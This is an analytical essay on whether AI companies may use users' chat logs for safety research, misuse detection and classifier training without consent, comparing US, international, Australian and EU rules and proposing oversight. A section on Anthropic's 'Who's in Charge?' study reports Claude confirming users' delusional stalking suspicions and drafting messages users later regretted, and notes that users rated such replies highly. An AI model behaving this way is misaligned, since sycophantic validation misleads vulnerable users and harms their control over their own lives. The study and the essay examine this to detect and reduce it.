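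OpenAI's different treatment of suicidal and violent users makes sense in this light. A suicidal user may need a private conversation more than a police visit, while a user planning to kill another person endangers someone who hasn't agreed to anything. But a frightened user might not know about the distinction or trust it. Real cases also don't always fit one category, since the man in Florida threatened to kill himself as well.

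A company could check whether monitoring deters users from discussing sensitive subjects, and it wouldn't have to read more chats to do so. For example, it could publish monthly counts of conversations about suicide or violent thoughts and see whether they fall after news of an arrest. A fall would be better evidence than a guess, though it wouldn't prove that people had stopped seeking help, since they might have turned to a friend or doctor.

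### What users could learn later

The fifth finding requires researchers to inform people afterwards only "whenever appropriate". A hospital may reasonably decide not to write to 40,000 former patients about a study of discharge days. An AI company can message users in their accounts at almost no cost, so it needs a better reason not to tell them.

In its policy on government requests for user data, OpenAI (2026) already promises to tell users before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids notice. It may also withhold notice in exceptional cases, such as an emergency in which telling the user could put someone in danger. If a court order requires secrecy, OpenAI tells the user after the order expires.

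This promise covers government demands, but not referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative or chats that its staff read and clear. A user whose records the police demand with a warrant therefore has a clearer promise of notice than one whom OpenAI reports voluntarily.

A company could match the notice to what happened:

| What happened to the chat | What the user could learn | When |
|---|---|---|
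| Software counted it in a study | The study's purpose and results, in a public report | On publication |
| Staff read it and cleared it | Why software flagged it and how to correct the record | Within 30 days |
| The company banned the user | Which rule she broke, in which passage, and how to appeal | Immediately, unless this would endanger someone |
| The company told the police | What it disclosed and to whom | When notice no longer endangers anyone or harms the investigation |

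For the novelist, the second row matters most, because she can't challenge a mistaken flag that she doesn't know exists.

The strongest objection to notifying users is that it could tip off an offender. Under American wiretap law, the people named in a wiretap order normally receive notice within 90 days after the surveillance ends, but a judge can postpone it for good cause. A company could set a similar deadline and require someone outside the safety team to approve each extension. It could then keep a real investigation secret and still eventually tell users who were cleared.

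Telling users that their conversations were reviewed can also cause harm. A message that says "we reviewed your conversation about leaving your husband" could be disastrous for a user whose husband reads her email. The company should put the details inside the account, where users can see them only after logging in again, and let users choose how it contacts them. If its classifiers make many mistakes, it will also send many alarming messages, which would be a reason to improve the classifiers rather than hide the mistakes.

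A company can use public reports to inform people it can't safely notify. OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include anonymised examples, but the company hasn't committed to publishing the number of bans or referrals by country. Its existing threat reports, such as *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describe banned accounts in detail, including one linked to a person in Chinese law enforcement. But users can't learn from case studies of successful bans how often the company makes mistakes. To show that, the company would have to publish how many chats staff read, how many they cleared, and how many appeals succeeded.

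### Minors and people in crisis

Research with children ordinarily requires a parent's permission and, if the child is old enough, the child's agreement. A review board can waive these requirements under criteria like those for adults, according to Western Illinois University's *Waiver or Alteration of the Requirements for Obtaining Informed Consent*. It can also waive parental permission if asking a parent wouldn't protect the child, for instance in a study of abused children, but it must then provide another protection.

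OpenAI began releasing a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 on August 18, 2026, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026). The company predicts users' ages and moves those it thinks are under 18 into the teenage version. It hasn't said how often it misclassifies adults, who must give proof of age to a separate age verification company to correct the mistake. Predictions can also miss children, so a company that excludes only accounts marked as teenage will still have some children's chats in its research data.

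Parents who link their account to their child's can't read the child's conversations. If software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, parents may receive an alert containing only the information they need to keep the child safe. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told parents when it deactivates their child's account for breaking its rules on violence.

These alerts are probably a good idea for most families. But a teenager whose father hits her might tell a chatbot because she can't tell him. Alerting him to her distress could put her in more danger, even if the alert didn't quote her. Reviewers should be able to contact a different adult or a child protection service instead, just as a board can replace a parent's permission with another protection.

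Alerts may also discourage some teenagers from seeking help. In 2002 Diane Reddy and colleagues published a survey of 950 girls under 18 at family planning clinics in Wisconsin. 59% said they would stop using some or all of the clinics' sexual health services, or delay tests or treatment for infections, if the clinics had to tell their parents that they wanted prescribed contraceptives. The girls were predicting their own behaviour, and alerts about acute distress would be sent to parents much less often than notices under a rule that covers every patient. Even so, OpenAI should find out whether teenagers with linked accounts talk less about self-harm than similar teenagers without them.

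Adults in crisis need extra protection too. The Common Rule requires review boards to ensure added safeguards for people who are vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, including people with impaired decision-making. Someone who types to a chatbot during a psychotic episode may not understand who could read her messages. A careful board would keep her chats out of general training data and want clinicians involved in any study that needed them.

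A company can sometimes ask for consent before a crisis. In April 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact it could notify if the user seemed to need support. A user can make that choice while she is well. The company could also ask her then whether researchers may study her conversations if she later becomes suicidal, and let her change her answer at any time.

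## Public benefit

American research ethics boards can't waive consent on the grounds that a study is valuable enough, because none of the five findings required for a waiver concerns the study's value. Many people believe that boards can do this, and a company would be relying on that belief if it argued that it shouldn't have to ask anyone's permission to study users in crisis because the research might save lives.

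### Where American boards consider benefit

Institutional review boards consider benefit when they decide whether to approve a study. Section 46.111(a)(2) of HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) requires the risks to be reasonable in relation to any benefits to the subjects and "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result".

This requirement applies even if everyone in the study consents. A board can let patients volunteer for a dangerous cancer trial because doctors would learn something important from it. But it couldn't waive the patients' consent, however much doctors would learn, because the trial poses more than minimal risk. A chatbot company that wanted a waiver would have to satisfy both the general requirement and the five findings.

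Under the general requirement, a board counts the importance of the knowledge a study may produce, but it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge as risks. For example, if researchers learn to recognise lonely people from the way they type, the board should not hold it against the study that advertisers might later use the method to find lonely customers.

Section 46.116(e) probably adds to the confusion, because it allows a waiver for research on "public benefit or service programs". The phrase refers to government programmes such as welfare payments, not to research that benefits the public. State or local officials must conduct or approve the study, and researchers must be unable to practicably carry it out without the waiver. In an earlier notice about research on benefit programmes, HHS (1982) cited projects that test charging people part of the cost.

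This provision doesn't require minimal risk, so it would be very useful to an AI company if it applied. It might cover a state agency that studied conversations with its own benefits chatbot, but it doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude.

### Codes that require public benefit

Some codes outside the United States make benefit a condition of waiving consent. Guideline 10 of the *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-Related Research Involving Humans*, from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), allows an ethics committee to waive consent only if the research has important social value, poses no more than minimal risk, and would not be feasible or practicable without the waiver. The committee should first consider whether a modified form of consent would be enough.

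Even harmless studies need social value. *Revised CIOMS International Ethical Guidelines* (2016), an article in the medical journal *JAMA*, says that research should address important and unsolved questions even when it poses few or minor risks. The CIOMS guidelines also warn that a well-designed study may lack social value if it isn't novel enough. For example, a company's tenth study counting flattering replies in conversation logs might lack social value for that reason.

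Australia's *National Statement on Ethical Conduct in Human Research* (2025), from the National Health and Medical Research Council, has a longer list, with nine conditions for an ordinary waiver of consent. It took effect on June 23, 2026. One condition is that the benefits justify any risks of harm from not seeking consent, and another is that there is no known or likely reason to think the participants would have refused. Anthropic would have trouble meeting the refusal condition, because the novelist's training setting is at least some reason to think the novelist would have refused.

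A separate Australian rule covers research that aims to expose illegal activity. The committee must find that the value of the exposure justifies the harm to the people exposed, that privacy and confidentiality are sufficiently protected, and that no law prohibits the waiver. A company might cite this rule to defend misuse detection. But the rule is for research, and only the value of exposing illegal activity can justify the harm. The novelist has committed no crime, and the same may be true of most people a classifier flags.

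| | US general waiver | CIOMS | Australia, ordinary waiver | Australia, exposing illegal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Only in the general approval test | Important social value | Must justify the risks of not asking | Must justify harm to the people exposed |
| Limit on risk | Minimal | Minimal | Low | None listed |
| Consent must be impracticable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |

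Australian committees can also approve an opt-out, which resembles the companies' default training settings. They can do so only if the public interest in the research substantially outweighs the public interest in privacy and the research needs nearly everyone to take part. Before using people's data, researchers must also make reasonable attempts to tell them about the research in plain language and give them time to decline, whereas Anthropic's safety exception doesn't let users decline.

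None of these codes allows a waiver of consent on the grounds of public benefit alone. If one did, the more important researchers thought their questions were, the less reason they would have to ask for consent, and most researchers think their questions are important. Participants would bear risks for other people's benefit without having had a chance to agree. CAHS's *Research Ethics Guideline* (2024), from a health service in Western Australia, states that waivers can bring significant public benefits but that there is "low public tolerance" for using people's information without consent.

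### What misuse detection achieves

OpenAI's threat reports show that misuse detection finds real abuse. *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (Çıtak, 2025) describes how the company disrupted more than 40 networks, including scammers, hackers and covert propagandists. In August 2026, OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia. The criminals used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. Such scams can target anyone with a phone, so the public benefits if a ban stops them.

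The benefit of banning propagandists is harder to judge. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes accounts that promoted a think tank. Some of the think tank's supposed researchers denied any affiliation with it. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts behind two more campaigns. An Iranian group had placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A Russian group had run a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for.

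The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and OpenAI mostly did not see them use it to create campaign material. Antoniuk (2026) adds in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be its employees' original work. The operators could therefore have continued most of the campaign without ChatGPT. The greater benefit was probably that OpenAI discovered the operation, shared information with the authorities and told the public.

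These figures count what the company found and don't measure how much harm it prevented. Çıtak reports that attackers mostly used AI to carry out familiar schemes faster. They can also move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching. Some already use more than one company's AI. Çıtak also reports that users OpenAI banned for seeking help with phishing and malware had asked about automations that would run on DeepSeek, a rival AI tool. Banning a scammer protects his victims only briefly if he can soon switch to another model.

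Some attackers still make an effort to use ChatGPT, so bans probably hinder them. According to Bot Mutiny, the Russian operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around OpenAI's block on access from Russia. But a company that defends monitoring by its benefits should compare it with alternatives that don't require anyone to search the novelist's chats, such as better fraud checks at banks. It could also publish how many banned groups came back and how many it later found using other tools.

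### Whether flagged chats improve classifiers

Developers can build a useful classifier from invented examples, so the relevant benefit is how much adding users' flagged chats improves it. The published figures mostly don't measure that improvement. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says that it sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and that it was tuning the thresholds. A developer can change a threshold without training on new chats.

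OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and 16% in cases of harm to others. The internal tests behind these results imitated high-risk conversations and measured ChatGPT's replies, not a classifier's accuracy on real traffic.

A company could measure the benefit directly by training one classifier on invented and volunteered chats and another on the same material plus flagged chats, then running both on real conversations. If, hypothetically, the flagged chats reduced the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.08%, the second classifier would wrongly flag 20,000 fewer conversations out of 100 million harmless ones. Much of that benefit would go to people like the novelist, and it could be a good reason to use the chats if the other conditions held. Without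 such a comparison, a board would have to take the benefit on trust.

### What researchers have learned from real conversations

Alignment researchers have published better evidence in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They examined 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025, for ways that Claude might undermine its users' control over their own lives. They used Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising chats without staff reading them.

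The researchers looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might lead users to believe false things, let Claude make moral judgments for them, or let Claude make personal decisions that should reflect their own values. One model screened out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of them, users believed conspirators were stalking them, and Claude told them their suspicions were confirmed. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software development.

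The researchers also looked for signs that the potential harm had happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

These rates are approximate. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but one level on a four-level scale can be the difference between moderate and severe. The researchers examined each conversation separately, partly to protect privacy, so they usually couldn't see what a user did next.

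The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This finding is useful to the public because a developer who trains a chatbot to earn good ratings could make the problem worse. The team published its prompts and rating scales, so other companies can look for the same problem in their own chatbots.

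OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that in a given week, 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some overlap. OpenAI said it has to tolerate some false positives to find conversations this rare.

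OpenAI also estimated, based partly on real traffic, that an updated model gave replies that fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often, though the company both set those standards and did the measuring. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from an older one, GPT-4o, but they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Even the smaller improvement found by the clinicians would matter a great deal if it held for a million people a week.

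But researchers can sometimes do a valuable study using only chats from people who agreed to it. One collection from paid American volunteers contains about 395,000 conversations. If severe reality distortion were as common there as in Claude's traffic, researchers would find about 300 cases. That is enough for a fair estimate of the rate, although people experiencing delusions may be less likely to volunteer.

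### When the company benefits too

Some of the abuse that companies detect mainly threatens their own business. According to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026), OpenAI identified more than 15,000 accounts in a campaign to distil the model behind ChatGPT, which means training another model on its answers. A copy might lack ChatGPT's safeguards, which is a legitimate public concern, but OpenAI would want to stop competitors from copying its product anyway.

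In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described two groups of banned accounts, both probably from China. One group had generated comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity prices. Americans have an interest in knowing when foreign accounts are trying to manipulate a debate that OpenAI calls legitimate, though the company also stands to benefit if data centres get built.

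Work with a commercial motive can still benefit the public. Ethics boards approve drug trials even though drug companies profit from them. A board could ignore the company's gain and ask whether the remaining benefit is enough to justify using the logs. The Cambodian scam case would do well on this test, while the result in the distillation case would depend on how dangerous a copy of the model would be. Sharma and colleagues' study does especially well because it gives companies a reason to avoid replies that their users like.

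The safety and commercial benefits are harder to separate when the same data serve both. If Anthropic uses the novelist's chapter to teach a classifier that her question is fiction, the benefit is mostly safety. If it also trains a generative model on the chapter, Claude may get better at writing crime scenes, and the company gets free material for its product. Anthropic could avoid this by using chats obtained through the safety exception only for classifiers. It already bars itself from training on the text it monitors for some business customers, so it can keep safety data separate.

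The public benefits of alignment research often can't be cleanly separated from the commercial ones, because a chatbot that stops encouraging delusions is both safer and a better product. A board should count that improvement as a public benefit, since users would have good reason to want it even if it earned the company nothing.

### Findings that stay private

A company can also discover an important problem from users' chats and tell nobody. Its users still benefit if it fixes the problem, but people who use other chatbots don't, and outsiders can't check whether the fix worked. A company that publishes only its successes can make its research look more useful than it is. A board should ask who will receive the knowledge before giving much weight to its importance.

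Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. For example, publishing the phrases a classifier misses would help poisoners evade it. But a company could publish the classifier's error rate without the phrases, or withhold them until it had fixed the fault.

Australia's rules require each institution to publish summaries of all its research projects that received a waiver of consent. If a project aims to expose illegal activity, the institution must wait until the research is finished before publishing its summary. This is a practical model for AI companies, which could publish a summary of every study of users' chats, including those with embarrassing results. The novelist would then at least know what kinds of research might include her conversations.

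### A duty to contribute

Perhaps users owe safety researchers some help. CIOMS gives reasons for a similar duty in its commentary on health registries, such as those for cancer, to which doctors often have to submit patients' data. Researchers need accurate information about the whole population, missing cases can bias the data in ways nobody can detect, and the burdens and benefits should fall fairly on everyone. A parallel argument for chatbots would be:

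1. Users benefit from chatbots that researchers have made safer by studying earlier users' conversations.
2. This research is less reliable when some people refuse, because they may differ from those who agree.
3. If software does the counting and nobody reads the text, contributing costs each user almost nothing.
4. It is unfair to benefit from other people's contributions while refusing to make such a small one.
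5. So users have a duty to contribute to this kind of research.

This argument is better than saying that users consented by accepting the terms, because it doesn't depend on whether they read them. The second premise is especially strong for people in distress, because if the research leaves them out, developers may build chatbots that work well for other people but not for them.

The third premise limits the duty, which covers a count of flattering replies but not a contractor reading the novelist's chapter, and certainly not a search that could lead to her losing her account. Someone could also reject the fourth premise for a commercial product, since many users already pay for the chatbot and never agreed to join a shared project.

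Even if the duty exists, that doesn't entitle a company to enforce it. Most people have some duty to give to charity, but a charity can't take the money from their bank accounts. With compulsory registries, a government decides what people must contribute, and the law limits what officials may collect. CIOMS says that when a use of registry data no longer clearly counts as public health activity, researchers must get consent or meet the conditions for a waiver. An AI company would decide for itself what its users must contribute, take it, and keep the results private if it wished.

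Because of that objection, the argument fails to justify what companies do now, but a legislature could address much of the objection. It could require every large chatbot company to count certain harms in the same way and report the totals to a public body, which would publish them. The novelist would then bear the same small burden as everyone else, under a law she could vote to change.

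## Who approves the use

A hospital researcher who wants a waiver of consent for her study must describe the study to an institutional review board, which decides whether to grant it. The decision covers only what she described. An AI company usually approves its own use of chat logs, often under a privacy policy that permits "research" in general.

### How independent review boards are

Under section 46.107 of the Common Rule, a board needs at least five members from varied backgrounds. At least one must be a scientist and one a non-scientist. At least one must have no other connection to the institution, personally or through close family. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but can't take part in the review. The board gives its decision in writing, with reasons if it refuses. The institution's managers can stop a study that the board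 has approved, but they can't approve one it has refused.

These rules guarantee less independence than they seem to. The same person can be both the non-scientist and the outsider, so four of the five members can be employees. The chair or one experienced member can often approve a minimal-risk study alone, and the study of 40,000 hospital records would probably be reviewed this way. The 2017 revision also ended yearly review for most such studies, although researchers still need approval before they change anything.

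Boards can also disagree about the same study. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Lee Green and colleagues, 2006) describes submitting one low-risk study at 43 sites of the American veterans' health system. One site exempted it, ten gave it expedited review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals.

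Commercial boards also have a conflict of interest, because they earn fees from the people whose studies they review. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, invented a company and a surgical gel and asked boards to approve a trial of the gel. Two boards refused, but Coast IRB, a commercial board, approved it unanimously. In 2023 the GAO reported that commercial boards' share of reviews of experimental drug research had risen from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. It also found that federal officials inspected few boards and had not worked out how to measure whether boards protect people.

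University boards don't depend on fees in the same way, but their universities want the grants. An AI company therefore wouldn't prove much by announcing that a board it paid had approved its work. But even a lax board requires a researcher to write down, before she starts, whose records she wants, why she needs them and who will see them. An inspector can later compare that description with what she did.

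### How companies approve their own studies

Companies mostly rely on internal privacy and safety teams, access controls and audit logs. An access control limits who can open a chat, and an audit log records who opened it. Both help stop employees from reading chats out of curiosity, but neither is a way to decide whether a study should happen. If an authorised researcher read the novelist's poisoning scene to learn how crime writers use Claude, the log would show nothing wrong.

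An earlier version of Anthropic's privacy policy lists "research and development" among the company's legitimate interests, alongside detecting misuse. The policy doesn't mention an ethics committee, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a procedure for approving studies of users' chats.

Meta, then called Facebook, described its process in more detail in 2016, when two employees, Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva, published *Evolving the IRB* after criticism of the company's experiment on users' emotions. They explained that managers reviewed research proposals first and sent more sensitive ones to a group of employees with expertise in areas such as law, policy and ethics. The group could ask outsiders for advice, but Facebook made the decision.

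Microsoft Research has its own institutional review board. Google DeepMind has a committee for research on human behaviour, which its researchers cite in papers about people they recruited. Neither fact shows that a committee reviews work that searches ordinary users' chats for misuse or uses them to train classifiers.

OpenAI has used university review boards for some of its research, including its trial with MIT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, is a closer precedent because it used ordinary users' conversations. Software classified more than a million conversations, and the researchers excluded people who had opted out of training. Harvard's review board approved the study, which a Harvard economist co-wrote. OpenAI's researchers reported no such approval for their study of emotions in heavy users' traffic.

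So outside review of chat research is feasible, but whether it happens may depend on who the co-authors are. That is a poor criterion, because the most intrusive work may have no academic authors. None of the five companies appears to publish a list of the log studies it has approved and refused.

### The legitimate interests test

European law also allows companies to use personal data without consent, but on different conditions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company can rely on its legitimate interests if it identifies the interest, shows that using the data is necessary for it, and ensures that people's fundamental rights don't override it (Euronews, 2024).

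The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The purpose step is the easiest to pass. The EDPB's examples of possible legitimate interests include developing a conversational agent, detecting fraud and improving threat detection in an information system, so Anthropic could probably pass this step for a safety classifier and for Claude itself.

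A use is necessary only if less intrusive means, such as invented examples or volunteers' chats, couldn't serve the same purpose equally well. This step also limits how much data the company can use. A company that wants to train on 50,000 flagged chats should have to explain why 5,000 wouldn't produce an equally accurate classifier.

The company then balances its interest against the effects on users, including what they could reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, mentioning a use in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily mean users expect it. This is a problem for Anthropic's safety exception, because the novelist turned training off and the exception appears in terms she may never have read.

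| European rule | Closest condition for an American waiver | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate purpose | None of the five findings | A commercial purpose can qualify |
| Necessity | Impracticability; need for identifiable data | The company doesn't have to show that asking for consent is impracticable |
| Balancing | Minimal risk; rights and welfare | A strong interest can justify more than minimal risk |
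| Duty to inform | Informing people afterwards | The duty normally applies when the company collects the data |
| Right to object | None, though refusing broad consent is similar | A user can object after the use has begun |

The difference in the second row matters most for chatbots. An American board would refuse to waive consent for a clinic's sixty current patients because the researcher could ask them. Under the European test, a company may be allowed to proceed without consent even if it could easily ask its users. The difference in the third row helps misuse detection, which is too risky to qualify for a waiver but could pass the European test if the company limited access and corrected its mistakes.

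The European rules require more disclosure. When a company collects people's data, it must normally tell them its purposes, its legal basis and who will receive the data, whereas a hospital with a waiver might never tell its patients about the use of their data.

The company also applies the test to itself. If a use is likely to be high-risk, the company must first write an impact assessment, and it must consult the regulator if it can't reduce the risk. Many companies must also appoint a data protection officer, whom they can't instruct on how to do the job or dismiss for doing it. The officer is more independent than an ordinary employee, but gives advice and can't veto a use. In most cases, no outsider examines the company's reasoning unless someone complains or a regulator investigates.

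### The right to object

If the novelist lives in Dublin, she can object under Article 21 of the GDPR to the use of her poisoning scene, on grounds relating to her particular situation. She might explain that the scene is fiction and that the chat also describes her brother's addiction. Anthropic would then have to stop using the scene unless it could show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needed the chat for legal claims.

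Her objection shifts the burden of proof to Anthropic, which would have a strong answer if she were really planning to poison someone, but a weak one once a reviewer had cleared her.

But the right to object is hard to use. The novelist can't object to the use of a flagged chat if she doesn't know it was flagged. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that the right becomes largely theoretical after training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a finished model. A company could make the right more useful by telling users about a planned use a month before training starts.

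### Health and other sensitive data

A legitimate interest isn't enough to justify using health information, or data that reveal someone's religion, politics, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using these data unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. The exception for scientific research depends on further EU or national law.

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on Meta's collection of data from outside Facebook. It held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition on processing sensitive data covers the whole set unless an exception applies. The prohibition could therefore cover entire sets of chat logs, because software can't reliably find all the health information in them.

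Even the novelist's explicit consent wouldn't cover her brother, and his addiction treatment is health information about him. American boards have no separate rule of this kind for waivers, but they would consider the sensitivity of his information when they judged the risk.

### What companies must tell users about contractors

In September 2025 the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors for comments. It replaced their names with codes and passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which couldn't tell who had written them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte might receive their comments.

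The court held that coded data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. But the SRB could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them about possible recipients when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

Constantin applies the ruling to Project Lily, in which contractors read real ChatGPT conversations. On this reading, OpenAI can't justify not telling users on the grounds that contractors don't see usernames. The case concerned the rules for EU institutions, which closely resemble the GDPR, so the comparison is fair. But the ruling requires disclosure, not consent. A regulator would have to decide whether the disclosure on OpenAI's help page is clear and early enough.

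### Italy's fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in an order dated November 2, 2024. According to Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), OpenAI's violations included training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and not giving users the information it owed them. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

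A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled the entire order on March 18, 2026. The court ruled on jurisdiction and didn't examine the alleged violations, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. The GDPR generally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European base, which for OpenAI is Ireland.

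The judgment therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI's training was lawful, but it leaves European users with little evidence that regulators will enforce the test. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the order the only final GDPR enforcement decision of its kind and summarizes the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". If a company judges its own interests and no regulator's decision against it survives, the European test may protect users less than its wording suggests.

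### Proposed changes to European law

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A new article would recognise developing and operating AI as a possible legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* notes that companies would still have to show that the processing is necessary, balance their interests against those of the people whose data they use, and give those people an unconditional right to object.

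National governments opposed adding the article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the version they agreed on October 21 includes it as Article 88bis. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position.

The privacy group noyb, in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026), argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads it more narrowly, because a company that relies on legitimate interests must still balance them against people's rights. Cornelißen's reading seems better, but noyb is right that the safeguards the governments mention, including the right to object under Article 21, already apply.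 That right is also weaker than the unconditional one the Commission proposed, since a company can override an ordinary objection.

The governments would also allow sensitive data in training material if it is there only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May 2026, would have limited this exception further by excluding sensitive data that companies collect through prompts while people use an AI system. If the final law contains that limit, a company would need another exception to use the health information the novelist typed about her brother.

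Under the May draft's explanatory text, regulators should also decide case by case whether a company's work is research, based on the work's objective features and not only on the company's own description. That would make it harder for an AI company to label ordinary product development "safety research".

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with EU governments and the Commission. The existing test applies until any changes become law.

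### Proposals for outside review

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed in 2013 that companies set up "consumer subject review boards", small committees that would check studies of customers against ethical principles. Such a board could examine a planned use of chat logs even if the work didn't count as research under the Common Rule. An AI company could appoint an engineer, a privacy lawyer, a psychologist and several outsiders who use its products to its review board. A crime novelist would be useful when the board discussed harmless conversations flagged by mistake.

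Outside members achieve little if the company can ignore them. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an ethics board with outside experts. In 2022 a majority advised against even a limited trial of Taser-armed drones, but the company announced plans to develop them anyway. Axon paused the project after nine of the twelve members resigned, whereas a veto would have let the board stop it without resigning.

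OpenAI created an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025, with eight outside specialists. The council gives advice, and OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions. A council like this might improve a study of users in crisis, but its members can't stop one. To approach a review board's independence, a company would have to give outsiders a majority, let them refuse a study, and pay them the same whatever they decide. It should also appoint them for fixed terms, so that it can't quietly replace members who refuse studies.

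Publishing protocols would cost less. Before a study began, the company would post its purpose, which chats it would use, who could read them and when it would delete its copies. For example, it might announce that twenty reviewers would label 5,000 flagged fiction chats for a classifier and that it would delete the training copies after six months. The novelist could then object before training started. In 2005, medical journals began refusing to publish clinical trials that researchers had not registered in advance. That incentive works only on people who want to publish, and an AI company often doesn't, so a regulator would probably have to require the protocols.

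If a protocol would help attackers, the company could give it to the board in full at once and publish it a year later.

A board that reads only protocols can't tell whether the company followed them. To check, auditors need access to the audit logs, the code that selects chats and a sample of the chats that staff opened. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. It bars fees that depend on the result and limits how long a platform can keep the same auditor. The platform still chooses and pays its auditor, so this resembles a commercial review board with better safeguards. A regulator could further reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors and collecting the fees itself.

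An audit's chance of catching improper access depends on how many accesses it checks. Suppose staff opened 10,000 chats in a year, and 100 of those accesses had nothing to do with the approved purpose. An auditor who checked 200 accesses at random would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one improper access. Checking 300 would raise the chance to about 95%. To limit how many more private conversations the audit exposed, the auditor could start with the stated reason for each access and read the chat only if the reason looked doubtful.

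Of these proposals, a board with a veto would be the most useful for overseeing alignment research and classifier training, because the company can usually describe that work before it starts. Audits matter more for misuse detection, where much of the harm comes from individual decisions that the company can't predict when it writes a protocol.

### Live threats

The main objection to outside review is that it takes too long. If someone finds a new way to get bomb instructions from a chatbot on a Saturday night, the company may need to search its logs within minutes. A board that meets monthly would be too slow, let alone an approval process that takes 19 months. Companies might also fail to act against dangerous users while waiting for permission.

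A board can avoid most of this delay by approving a class of monitoring in advance. It might allow the company to search for signs of planned poisonings, bombings and shootings for one year, on several conditions:

- Software searches first, and staff open only the chats it flags.
- Staff record a reason each time they open one.
- A second person confirms any ban or police report, before it takes effect if there is time.
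- The company deletes cleared chats within 30 days.

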